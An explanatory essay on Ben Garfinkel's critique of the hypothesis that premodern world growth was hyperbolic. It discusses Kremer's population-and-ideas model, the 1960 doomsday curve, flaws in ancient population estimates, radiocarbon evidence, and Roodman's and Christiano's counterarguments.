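# Ben Garfinkel's critique of hyperbolic growth and the singularity inference

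## What did Garfinkel test, and why would hyperbolic growth imply a singularity?

World output now grows by a few percent a year, but for most of the last ten thousand years it grew far more slowly. In September 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, posted a long study of this change, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Garfinkel (2020) asked whether growth over the next several centuries will hold steady, rise radically or fall back toward zero. He concluded that the past gives less reason to expect an explosion in growth than many people had supposed. By growth he meant growth in total output, not in output per person. If output and population both double, the economy has grown by his measure even though people are no richer on average.

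Garfinkel tested the claim, which he named the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that from the start of farming until the twentieth century the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size. He found very little support for it, though he did not conclude that it is false. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he saw almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend, and he thought a one-off transition fitted the evidence at least as well. The best-grounded premodern figures are mildly at odds with the hypothesis, and most of the others are so unreliable that Garfinkel describes the general state of knowledge as ignorance.

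### How a curve reaches infinity

The hypothesis is easiest to handle as a formula:

growth rate = a × size^b

Here a sets the overall pace, and the exponent b sets how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. If b is above 0, the growth rate rises with size, and the growth is hyperbolic. Garfinkel's hypothesis, that the growth rate rises in proportion to size, is the case b = 1.

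Each time the size doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^b, so the next doubling takes 1/2^b as long. With b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the next three take 25, 12.5 and 6.25, and the total never passes 100 years however many are added. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the singularity is the date when that time ends.

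A short calculation gives that date. Call the current growth rate g and look at 1/g, which is 100 when growth is 1% a year and 50 when it is 2%. Since g varies as size^b, it rises b times as fast, in percentage terms, as size does, which is to say at the rate b × g. Its reciprocal shrinks at that same rate, and b × g × (1/g) is just b. So 1/g falls by exactly b every year until it hits zero, and

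time left to infinity = 1 / (b × g)

With b = 1 and growth of 1% a year, that is 100 years. For the second case, take b = 0.55, the value that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated for gross world product, and growth of 3% a year. The answer is about 61 years. (Roodman's own projected date is earlier, because it comes from a curve fitted to the whole record and not from one year's growth rate.)

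| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, growth 1% | 69 years | 69 | 69 | 69 | never |
| b = 1, growth starts at 1% | 50 years | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 100 years |
| b = 0.55, growth starts at 3% | 19 years | 13 | 9 | 6 | 61 years |

Any positive exponent, not just 1, implies a singularity, and a smaller one only postpones the date. Roodman argued in the thread under Garfinkel's post that testing whether history points toward a singularity means testing whether b is above 0. Rejecting only b = 1 shows that growth didn't accelerate at one particular speed. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had first tested b = 1 and later revised only parts of the document to test b > 0, which he admitted left it confusing in places.

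However, accelerating growth doesn't by itself imply a singularity. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee in which growth rates rise with the logarithm of population and technology. Doubling times in such a model keep shrinking, roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, but the sum of that series is infinite, so growth speeds up forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. A singularity requires the growth rate to rise as a power of size, and the two patterns may be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

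Physics forbids infinite output, and nobody in this debate expects it. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of where the system might be heading, either to enormously higher output or to a breakdown because growth has depleted something the system depends on.

### Kremer's reason for expecting it

The standard explanation for why growth would depend on size comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer's model, which Garfinkel examined alongside the data, combines an assumption about ideas with an assumption about food.

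Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a million, a property economists call nonrivalry. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Kremer's simple model treats each idea as a percentage improvement in the level of technology, A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to population, P.

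Output depends on technology (A), population (P) and a fixed quantity of land, which is set to 1. If land's share is one third, a figure Kremer considers generous, output is A × P^(2/3). Doubling the population therefore less than doubles output, and output per person is A / P^(1/3).

The last step is Malthusian. Above a certain income, people have more surviving children and the population grows; below it, the population shrinks. Income therefore returns to that level. For income to stay constant, P^(1/3) must grow as fast as A, so population must grow three times as fast as technology. A 1% improvement in farming leads to about 3% more people, each as poor as before. Since technology's growth rate is proportional to population, population's growth rate is too, which gives the formula above with b = 1. Researchers use population as a stand-in for ancient output because the two move together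 while income per person stays flat.

Kremer applies the model only to the world as a whole, or to regions with no contact between them. Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, so the model doesn't explain why small countries grow faster than large ones.

The assumption that every idea adds a fixed percentage is a strong one, and Kremer relaxes it. In the notation of the forum thread, his general equation for ideas is

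dA/dt = a × P^b × A^c

where dA/dt is the yearly addition to technology. **The b in this equation is a different parameter from the exponent b used everywhere else here.** It measures how the flow of ideas depends on the number of people, while c measures how it depends on the technology they already have. The simple model has both at 1. If c is lower than 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, as if people had picked the low-hanging fruit.

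Applying the same Malthusian step to this equation makes population growth proportional to P raised to the power b − (1 − c)/3. With b = 1 and c = 0, the power is 2/3, so growth accelerates more slowly but is still hyperbolic. Kremer also found that b = 6/5 and c = 2/5 bring the power back to exactly 1 and yield steady 2% technological growth under modern conditions, where population no longer simply follows income. The same equation for ideas can therefore fit both accelerating growth in the past and steady growth today.

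The model can also fail to accelerate. Garfinkel reports that estimating a key parameter from more recent data may leave it with no hyperbolic growth. With b at 1, c would have to drop to −2 before the power reached zero, so research productivity can decline quite a lot before then. Roodman makes the same general point about evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

Garfinkel also doubts the model because of what it leaves out. In a thought experiment he calls unfair, he keeps the world of 10,000 BC as it was but gives it the population of 2020. If c is even slightly below 1, the technology of these billions of hunter-gatherers should soon grow faster than ours does, because they have all the easy discoveries still ahead of them. Few people would believe that. This doesn't refute the model for the range of conditions that actually occurred, but it does make "more people, more ideas"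 seem an inadequate explanation of why 1950 differed from the Stone Age. Garfinkel's reading on the history of agriculture also led him to think that the model probably overstates how much of premodern growth came from innovation.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Kremer's test of population growth against population followed an exercise from a generation earlier. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* that fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, with an exponent of almost exactly 1. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, the date in the article's title. They wrote that their descendants would not starve but be "squeezed to death". The article became a sensation in newspapers and magazines around the world, as the historian Alan MacEachern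 (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*.

The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster and his two coauthors' article gives a central estimate of 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Roodman suspects that the three picked the date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it. The curve itself was more serious. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have come within 300 years of the same date, and Napoleon within 30.

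They had no theory of invention behind their equation. Kremer remarks that they simply posited it and showed that it fitted the data. They argued that creatures able to communicate can form coalitions against nature, so humans, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, might find life easier as their numbers grow.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, and the global birth rate has fallen to roughly half its 1960 level (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The curve predicted that by 2016 the population would be about 17 billion and doubling every five years. On the predicted date, November 13, 2026, the world had around 8.3 billion people (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), and demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about too few births.

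The forecast of total population stayed accurate for decades after growth stopped following the hyperbolic trend. MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. This happened because population was growing faster than the curve required just as its growth stopped accelerating. In 1960 the curve required growth of about 1.5% a year, while in Kremer's figures the actual rate over that decade was 2%. By 1990 the curve required 2.7%, but the world had managed only 1.8% in the 1980s and was using up its lead.

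Cohen argues that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing smaller families. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but a little unfair to von Foerster. The 1960 article ends by calling for a way to hold population steady, and estimates that this would require roughly halving the birth rate, which is close to what happened. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant it as a tongue-in-cheek prod to act on population growth.

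The outcome doesn't count much against Kremer's theory. In the fuller version of the model, population can't respond instantly to better technology. Once technology improves fast enough, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. The Malthusian step then stops working, and population growth falls. The model therefore predicts that hyperbolic growth will end, and anyone who projects a singularity from it has to explain what could take over population's former role.

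### From population to AI

Scott Alexander took up that problem in a 2019 essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which Garfinkel cites as a particularly clear summary of the hypothesis. Alexander, who credits most of the good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, looked at economic output instead of population. He plotted the world economy's doubling time at various dates, with both axes logarithmic. The points lay near a straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960, doubling times stopped falling and the points left the line.

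The chart's appearance depends partly on Alexander's decision to count time in years before 2020, which spreads out the most recent points on a logarithmic axis. One reader found that counting back from 2050 or 2100 bunched them together so much that a straight line nearly passed through them. Alexander replied with a graph by Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date and has the same bend.

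Alexander attributed the bend to a break in Kremer's loop. For thousands of years, more output had meant more food, more people and so more inventors. After fertility fell, extra output went into machines instead, and, as he put it, "tractors can't invent things". On this reading, the break cancelled the singularity in 1960, but AI might repair the loop and make a singularity possible again. If money can buy AI systems that do research, then output again produces researchers, without the wait for children to grow up.

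Garfinkel notes that longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, usually treat the record of hyperbolic growth as evidence that growth will accelerate again. This inference has two parts. One is the claim that AI could repair the feedback loop, which one might accept without any view on ancient history. The other is the historical record, which adds support only if the loop really did drive growth for ten thousand years.

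In the view Garfinkel calls "stable dynamics", a single process drove growth from the Neolithic to the twentieth century, and growth rates were generally rising, though noisily, long before the Industrial Revolution. The rival "phase transition" view holds that the process changed around the Industrial Revolution, when some barrier to growth disappeared or some new feedback began. Both views allow for the surge of the last few centuries, so distinguishing them requires older data.

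## How much is known about ancient population and output?

Most countries held their first census in the nineteenth century or later, so every figure for the world's population in 5000 BC is an estimate. Most estimates in use derive from a handful of books.

### Where the standard figures come from

In Kremer's table of world population, the figures before 10,000 BC come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who published them in 1960. The figures from 10,000 BC until the early twentieth century come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*, and later figures come mostly from the United Nations.

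Kremer says the atlas based its figures for years before 200 BC on archaeological and anthropological evidence. Garfinkel traced their sources and concluded that the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Over roughly that period, the population in Kremer's table rises from 4 million to 100 million.

Small disagreements between sources about ancient population can change estimated growth a good deal. McEvedy and Jones put the population in 10,000 BC at 4 million, while the growth rate that Kremer took from Deevey implies about 5.3 million. Kremer kept Deevey's rate for the preceding 15,000 years because switching sources partway would have cut measured growth by about 60%.

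Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out a deeper problem with Deevey's own figures. Deevey assumed that the area humans occupied had grown steadily for a million years, and that the number of people per square kilometre had grown too. Birchenall argues that multiplying the two produces accelerating growth by construction. That also depends on the size and timing of the increases, because if area and density each grow by a constant percentage, so does population. But the acceleration still comes from Deevey's assumptions, not from any count of people.

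The assumption about density is doubtful. Foragers today live at lower densities in temperate regions than in tropical forests and grasslands, where there is more food, so spreading into colder places probably lowered density. Bands of foragers also died out and others resettled their land, so it is unlikely that the range widened steadily. Deevey later called his treatment "not very professional".

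Figures for ancient output depend on the population figures. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, took population from Kremer and multiplied it by estimates of income per person. To get those incomes, as Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, explains, De Long compared Kremer's population series with the economist Angus Maddison's income estimates for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and used the relationship between them to infer earlier incomes. In outline:

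output = population × (income inferred from population growth)

Once the relationship is fixed, the right-hand side depends only on population, so any acceleration in the population figures also appears in output. De Long also gives a version based on Maddison's assumption that income per person was constant before 1500, which makes early output population multiplied by a constant. Neither version can serve as a second, independent test of whether growth accelerated. De Long was open about this, calling the income estimates "largely-Malthusian" in a 2014 reprint on the website of the think tank Equitable Growth.

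Maddison's population figures are no more independent. He used the atlas extensively for the period before 1500, though he corrected it where newer research allowed. He changed 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500. His larger corrections included doubling the estimate for Peru in 1000 and more than doubling the one for the future United States in 1500.

| Series | Source of the early figures |
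|---|---|
| Deevey (1960) | Assumptions about the range and density of early humans |
| McEvedy and Jones (1978) | Earlier authors' estimates, and their own guesses |
| Kremer (1993) | Deevey before 10,000 BC, then McEvedy and Jones |
| De Long (1998) | Kremer's population, with income mostly inferred from it |
| Maddison (2001) | Largely McEvedy and Jones before 1500 |
| HYDE 3.2 (2017), a database of historical population and land use | Nearly identical to McEvedy and Jones |

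This shared ancestry undermines a natural reassurance. De Long remarked that it would hardly matter which authority he chose, since nearly all of them are close together. Kremer repeated his main test on three other sets of estimates and took the differences between them as a sign of how large the errors were. But authors who adjust one another's figures will agree even when all of them are wrong. Newberry finds that few of the series, if any, are properly independent, and that many recent ones contain numbers from 40 to 100 years ago. (Newberry drew heavily on notes by Garfinkel and Roodman, so this isn't quite a separate confirmation of Garfinkel's complaint.)

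### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

McEvedy and Jones admitted how little data they had, and joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky". They found almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and nothing usable for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century. For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, yet they gave figures back to 400 BC.

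Where evidence ran out, the researchers estimating ancient populations worked backward from the first census, gave similar countries the same growth rate, favoured totals that fit a smooth curve, or judged how many people each kind of economy could feed. For the period before 10,000 BC, they relied partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

The atlas's figures show these habits. Of the 79 countries with figures for both 1500 and 1600, it has 16% growing by exactly 25%. It gives Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. Even for England, where parish registers allow a check, the atlas has the population growing 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, while the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield found that it shrank slightly.

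Economists often treat such mistakes as "classical" measurement error, which is unrelated to the true value, as when a bathroom scale reads a little high or low at random. Classical error in a regression's outcome variable only makes the estimated effect less precise, but in an explanatory variable it pulls the estimate toward zero. A researcher who finds an effect anyway can therefore argue that the real one is larger.

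Kremer argues that if a population estimate is too low by chance, growth after that date will look too fast. Random errors therefore tend to link small populations with fast growth, the opposite of what his model predicts, so finding the predicted pattern despite these errors seems to support the model.

The atlas's errors aren't classical, however, because their size depends on the size of the population. McEvedy and Jones rounded populations below 1 million to the nearest 100,000, those between 1 and 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and larger ones more coarsely. They give Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, a rise of 39%, but allowing for rounding, the rise could be from roughly 20% to 60%. In simulations that restore the missing digits, the rounding error correlates strongly with the true population. Without knowing more about the errors, nobody can say which way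 they bias a regression.

Rounding matters most for comparisons between countries. It is a minor flaw for the world as a whole, because a total of 170 million, rounded to the nearest 5 million, is off by at most 1.5%. Circularity is more serious for the debate about hyperbolic growth. McEvedy and Jones defended their figures for medieval Poland by appealing to likely population densities, so they inferred the population from a view of the economy. An economist who then uses population as a proxy for output is partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinion of that economy. Maddison preferred their figures for Africa because they had assumed a more dynamic process of growth there.

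This goes further than Garfinkel's main complaint in 2020, that the figures are unreliable and the earliest ones almost baseless. Random errors blur a trend, but figures deduced from a theory of how economies develop can contain a trend that nobody observed. The problem also extends well past 400 BC, where Garfinkel's single paragraph stops, into centuries for which Kremer could point to Roman and Chinese censuses.

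The bias doesn't necessarily favour Kremer. He considered whether McEvedy and Jones had a model in mind when they compiled their atlas, and thought that if they did, it was one in which population jumps after great inventions and then levels off, which differs from his own. They also defended their world total for AD 1 by saying that it fitted an "exponentially rising curve". Favouring an exponential curve would tend to hide acceleration in the growth rate, whereas Deevey's assumptions tend to create it. So Garfinkel's finding of exponential growth before the Industrial Revolution, which comes from a regression on the atlas's figures, may also reflect an assumption built into the data.

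### Why genetic estimates don't help

Garfinkel had hoped that genetics might help avoid the guesswork. Mutations accumulate faster in large populations, so the diversity of living people's DNA gives some indication of how many ancestors they had. Geneticists express this as an "effective population size", which is the size of an idealised population, constant in number and mating at random, that would show the same diversity.

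Effective population size can be very different from the actual number of people. When a population's size changes over time, its long-run effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of its sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest values. A population that spends half its generations at 10,000 and half at 1 million has an effective size of about 20,000, although its average size is over 500,000.

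Actual population and effective population size can even move in opposite directions. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* gave the example of a tribe with better farming that wipes out a distant tribe and takes its land. The number of people may rise quickly while effective population size falls, because the victims' genetic diversity is lost. Ancient DNA suggests that such replacements were common. Garfinkel replied that he had hoped growth in effective size would be a tolerable guide to growth in actual numbers, but that the commenter was most likely right.

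The same difficulty weakens a test of Kremer's theory that Birchenall proposed. Genetic estimates imply that about 73% of people lived in Africa before farming. Farming began later there than elsewhere, so Birchenall infers that more people did not mean earlier invention. Birchenall acknowledges that effective population size isn't a census count, but argues that Africa's lead is too large for the difference to matter. Even if so, the comparison is about where people lived and doesn't show how fast the population grew.

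### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeology offers evidence independent of the atlas. Living things absorb radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in a bone or charcoal indicates its age. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP (3550–1550 BCE)* recounts that in 1987 John Rick proposed using the number of radiocarbon dates as a guide to population, reasoning that more people leave more sites and more sites yield more dates.

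Researchers convert each radiocarbon measurement into a spread of possible calendar years, because the amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere has varied. They then add up the spreads for a whole region. The height of the curve represents relative population, so it can show that a population doubled but not how many people there were.

Several things besides population can change the curve. The conversion to calendar years can produce false spikes, and rescaling each date's probability distribution to a standard total can add more, according to *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*. Archaeologists have dated some regions and periods far more thoroughly than others, and they need radiocarbon less where coins or inscriptions date a site. Farmers' settlements were probably larger than foragers', but the method normally gives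 each period's dates the same weight.

Older remains have also had longer to decay, which by itself makes a constant population look like a growing one. Researchers correct for this with a formula. The one used in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) implies that if people had left equal amounts of remains 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, about 2.4 times as much would survive from the later date.

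Garfinkel worked from the graphs and summary statistics in papers of this kind and did no statistical analysis of his own. Most of the graphs show large, concentrated spikes in population, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many, population is roughly flat or falling afterwards. Averaged over the few thousand years around a spike, growth was about as fast as in the standard estimates for AD 1 to 1500. If that is right, growth in some regions had already reached its late premodern pace thousands of years earlier, which fits poorly with a theory of steady acceleration.

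Studies of Europe support the pattern he describes. Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, found booms followed by busts after farming arrived, where researchers had usually assumed steady growth. The pattern appeared in 10 of 12 regions, with declines of 30% to 60%, according to Earth Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* notes that counts of settlements and houses, where they exist, also show booms and busts, which makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the method.

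Christiano doubted both the radiocarbon evidence and the interpretation of it. In his reply to Garfinkel, he said he didn't trust radiocarbon to track changes in growth when people were also changing how they lived and what they left behind, as foragers do when they take up farming. He had also fitted curves to simulated populations whose growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks, and individual runs looked much like the graphs. Two unrelated exponential curves joined together will fit such a run well, even though the underlying process never changed. He also suspected that researchers had attached the label "intensive agriculture" to whichever date growth picked up.

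Garfinkel conceded that he didn't know whether researchers had chosen the dates in that way. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon evidence is almost totally uninformative for choosing between steady acceleration and a one-off transition. He thought the other datasets were probably uninformative. His empirical case against early acceleration therefore depends heavily on the radiocarbon evidence, which he had studied only through other people's graphs.

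### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid and colleagues measured long-run growth directly, using 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. They found that between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Over a century, the population could grow or shrink at more than ten times the long-term rate, but about 90% of the time it stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the exponential trend.

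Early European farming populations grew at about the same rate, as did populations in Australia and across North America. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not raise the long-term growth rate, and suggest that climate or human biology kept it low everywhere. Something must have kept it low, because by their calculation, raising the average number of births per woman from 4.11 to 4.15 would have been enough to double it.

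A population growing at 0.041% a year multiplies about eighteenfold in 7,000 years. If the exponent b is 1, the growth rate should also have risen about eighteenfold, provided that the other peoples with whom these foragers could exchange ideas multiplied as much. Even with Roodman's value of 0.55 for b, it should have risen about fivefold. A steady rate is hard to reconcile with either prediction. But Zahid and colleagues fitted a constant rate without testing it against an accelerating one, and their data cover only two American states.

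As a further check, they cite an estimate of world population that doesn't use radiocarbon and gives a similar growth rate. That estimate comes from the HYDE project, whose figures are nearly the same as the atlas's, so the rate is being checked against informed guesswork. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* questions how well current methods estimate growth rates, given the gap between the estimates for ancient and recent foragers.

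### Later tests for acceleration

Garfinkel expected Alex Lintz's more rigorous analysis of the archaeological data to supersede most of his own writing about it. In his master's thesis, Lintz tested Kremer's theory against radiocarbon data and found that larger populations did not reliably grow faster. There were a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China after farming began, and no clear overall pattern until the last few centuries. Lintz, who had worked on the project with Garfinkel, warned that much of the thesis was rushed and that it contained errors that needed correcting, though probably not ones that would change the main results.

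A more recent study, *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024), appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It used a worldwide database of radiocarbon dates to examine eight regions in steps of 30 years, roughly a generation. Among both foragers and farmers, it found the relationship central to Kremer's theory, growth that speeds up as population rises. This happened in waves, typically lasting 365 years, in which growth accelerated as population rose, then slowed as it rose further. Lima, Gayo and colleagues argue that the Industrial Revolution was another such wave, powered by fossil fuels.

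Their equation for the growth rate R of a population of size N is

R = R_max − c × N − w / N

The last term represents the benefits of cooperation. w / N slows growth when N is small, but this effect weakens as N increases. The middle term represents competition for resources, which eventually slows growth again. R can never exceed R_max, so this feedback, unlike Kremer's, cannot produce a singularity.

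The rise and fall may also result partly from how Lima and colleagues chose their data. They smoothed the curves over 200 years and picked out uninterrupted periods of growth. Any such period begins as the growth rate climbs above zero and ends as it drops back to zero, so the rate will tend to rise and then fall whatever caused the growth. The Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis also concerns acceleration over ten thousand years rather than within a wave of a few centuries. It requires average growth across the booms and busts to rise from one millennium to the next. Lima and colleagues fitted each wave separately and did not test for that.

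## Do the figures show growth speeding up before the Industrial Revolution?

Even if the standard population figures were accurate, the answer would depend on the starting date. The populations below are from Kremer's series, as listed in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999), and the growth rates and doubling times are calculated from them.

| Period | Population, millions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
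|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.0045% | 15,500 years |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 to 170 | 0.07% | 980 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.044% | 1,560 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.094% | 730 years |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18% | 380 years |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.39% | 180 years |

Growth in the first millennium AD was ten times as fast as between 10,000 and 5000 BC, but more than a third slower than between 5000 BC and AD 1. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio of growth rates in any two rows by the logarithm of the ratio of typical populations gives a rough value for the exponent b. This is about 0.6 when AD 1–1000 is compared with the earliest period, which is strongly hyperbolic, but about −0.2 when it is compared with 5000 BC–AD 1, which is a slight slowdown.

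Growth from AD 1000 to 1500 was faster than the average for 5000 BC to AD 1 but slower than the 0.14% a year that the same series implies for 1000 to 200 BC, so it doesn't settle whether growth was speeding up before 1500. Growth clearly rose after 1500, which both sides accept.

### Garfinkel's regressions

Garfinkel fitted the growth formula to the population series from 10,000 BC, then refitted it as he extended the end date one data point at a time. He reported in the thread under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that b was not significantly above 0 until the data extended to about 1750. For data ending in 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

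That interval rules out b = 1 but not b = 0.3, which would still imply a singularity. So the regression failed to detect acceleration, but it didn't show that growth was constant. Garfinkel also compared the fit of an exponential with that of a hyperbola with b = 1. The exponential fitted better from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, but the two were about equally bad when he included 10,000 BC.

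The data points are unevenly spaced, and an ordinary regression gives a growth rate averaged over 5,000 years the same weight as one averaged over 50. When Garfinkel weighted each point by the length of its interval, b was significantly above 0 for most of the period, though still below 1. This result came mostly from the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BC, which makes up 43% of the years up to 1700. Without it, b was again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

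Garfinkel notes that this interval roughly corresponds to the first transition to farming. If farming was a one-off change, leaving the interval out is reasonable. A defender of steady acceleration could answer that the hypothesis predicts a very slow start, and that Garfinkel has dropped its best evidence. Either way, the result depends on two guesses, 4 million and 5 million.

Regressions that include the modern era do give a b well above 0, and Kremer's estimate of about 1 came from one of these. Garfinkel thinks people have made too much of this finding, and he uses an artificial case to show why. Suppose there was no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards. All the observations with small populations would have zero growth and all those with large ones would have 2%, so the regression would give a b significantly above 0. A positive b over the full record could therefore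 reflect either ten thousand years of acceleration or a single jump.

### Roodman's objections

Roodman thought this argument went too far, because Kremer had also checked whether his errors, the gaps between actual and predicted growth, were independent of one another. In the artificial case they wouldn't be, because a curve that rises with population would predict growth below 2% just after 1700 and above 2% later, so the errors would be positive at first and then negative. Garfinkel replied that he had meant only Kremer's main regressions.

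Roodman objected more broadly that if someone claims population follows a curve plus an error term, without saying how the errors behave, any curve fits. He doubted that a hypothesis worded as growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to output could be tested. Garfinkel agreed that he had never said what would count as confirmation. He proposed that, with perfectly accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a plausible model of the noise, the estimate of b should not be significantly below 0.5. His own interval for data to 1700, which started earlier than 5000 BC, reached up to about 0.5, so the hypothesis is borderline by that standard. He added that he had assumed simple, normally distributed noise, that a better treatment might change the result, and that the regressions had little effect on his views.

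Roodman's objection to testing only b = 1 matters most for the radiocarbon graphs. Garfinkel tested b > 0 on the population figures, but with the graphs he mostly kept to b = 1, because 0 and 1 are far enough apart that a graph's shape can provide at least weak evidence for one over the other. The radiocarbon evidence therefore counts against fast hyperbolic growth but provides little evidence for or against an exponent of 0.3.

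### A model with luck built in

Roodman, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, had already built a model that specified the noise. His paper is dated June 2020, though he posted it to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, and its data end in 2019. In simplified form, the model is

growth rate = a × size^b + d + random shock

where d is a constant that allows for depreciation, and a new shock arrives at every instant. Shocks have lasting effects. If someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, the economy becomes larger, and with b above 0 a larger economy grows faster from then on. Kremer's regression attaches a separate error to each observed growth rate and ignores this compounding. Roodman points out that this makes it inconsistent: applying Kremer's equation for five-year steps twice doesn't produce his equation for ten-year steps.

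The choice of method may greatly affect the estimate of b. For world population, Roodman's estimate is about half the 1.03 that Kremer found, although the two used different spans of data. For gross world product since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates b at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, which puts both 0 and 1 far outside the plausible range. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Within the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

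Including older data, or using annual instead of ten-yearly data after 1950, moves the median date to between 2041 and 2060. Fitting the model to population instead of output moves it to 2175, probably because fertility has fallen worldwide. Errors in the level of ancient output hardly affect the date. When Roodman multiplied or divided the earliest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, it moved by only three or four years. Recent data affect it much more. With the series cut off in 2000, the median date was 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later.

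None of this directly shows whether growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution. Roodman fitted the model to data that include the modern surge, and the alternative he rejected was constant growth throughout history. Garfinkel's alternative is a single jump in growth, which would also produce a positive b. Roodman was extrapolating a trend and had no reason to discard the best data, but Garfinkel was mainly testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, and nearly all the useful evidence for that comes from before it.

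In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) checked his model by refitting it to data ending in 1700 and simulating the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he fitted the model to all the data before each date. If the model were right, the chance of three given observations in a row all landing above the 90th percentile would be about one in a thousand. But output since 1990 has been lower than the model predicts.

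Roodman took the three high values as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and in the forum thread he granted that accelerations may be best seen as episodic. This is better evidence for Garfinkel's phase transition than Garfinkel's own regressions, because Roodman's model allows for both acceleration and luck, and the Industrial Revolution was still too sudden for the model to explain well. This evidence doesn't show that earlier growth was exponential, however, since growth could have accelerated slowly for millennia and then jumped.

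### Christiano's case for continuous acceleration

Christiano compared Roodman's noisy model, which he preferred to Kremer's smooth curve, with a series of three exponentials, one each for foraging, farming and industry. The series needs three growth rates and two dates at which they change, and with that many adjustable numbers it should fit well even if it is wrong. The version that matches our history also starts with a low probability, because a theory that lets growth jump at any date and by any amount spreads its probability over a huge number of possible histories.

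He also thought Garfinkel was being inconsistent. He argued that people take three exponentials seriously because they traditionally see farming and industry as sharp breaks, a view that rests on the same sort of guesswork Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. Garfinkel called this a fair point but said he wasn't committed to neat exponentials. The alternative he found most likely was that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough limit on how fast it could go. A commenter found the appeal to fewer parameters only mildly persuasive, since knowledge of how similar systems behave could easily outweigh it.

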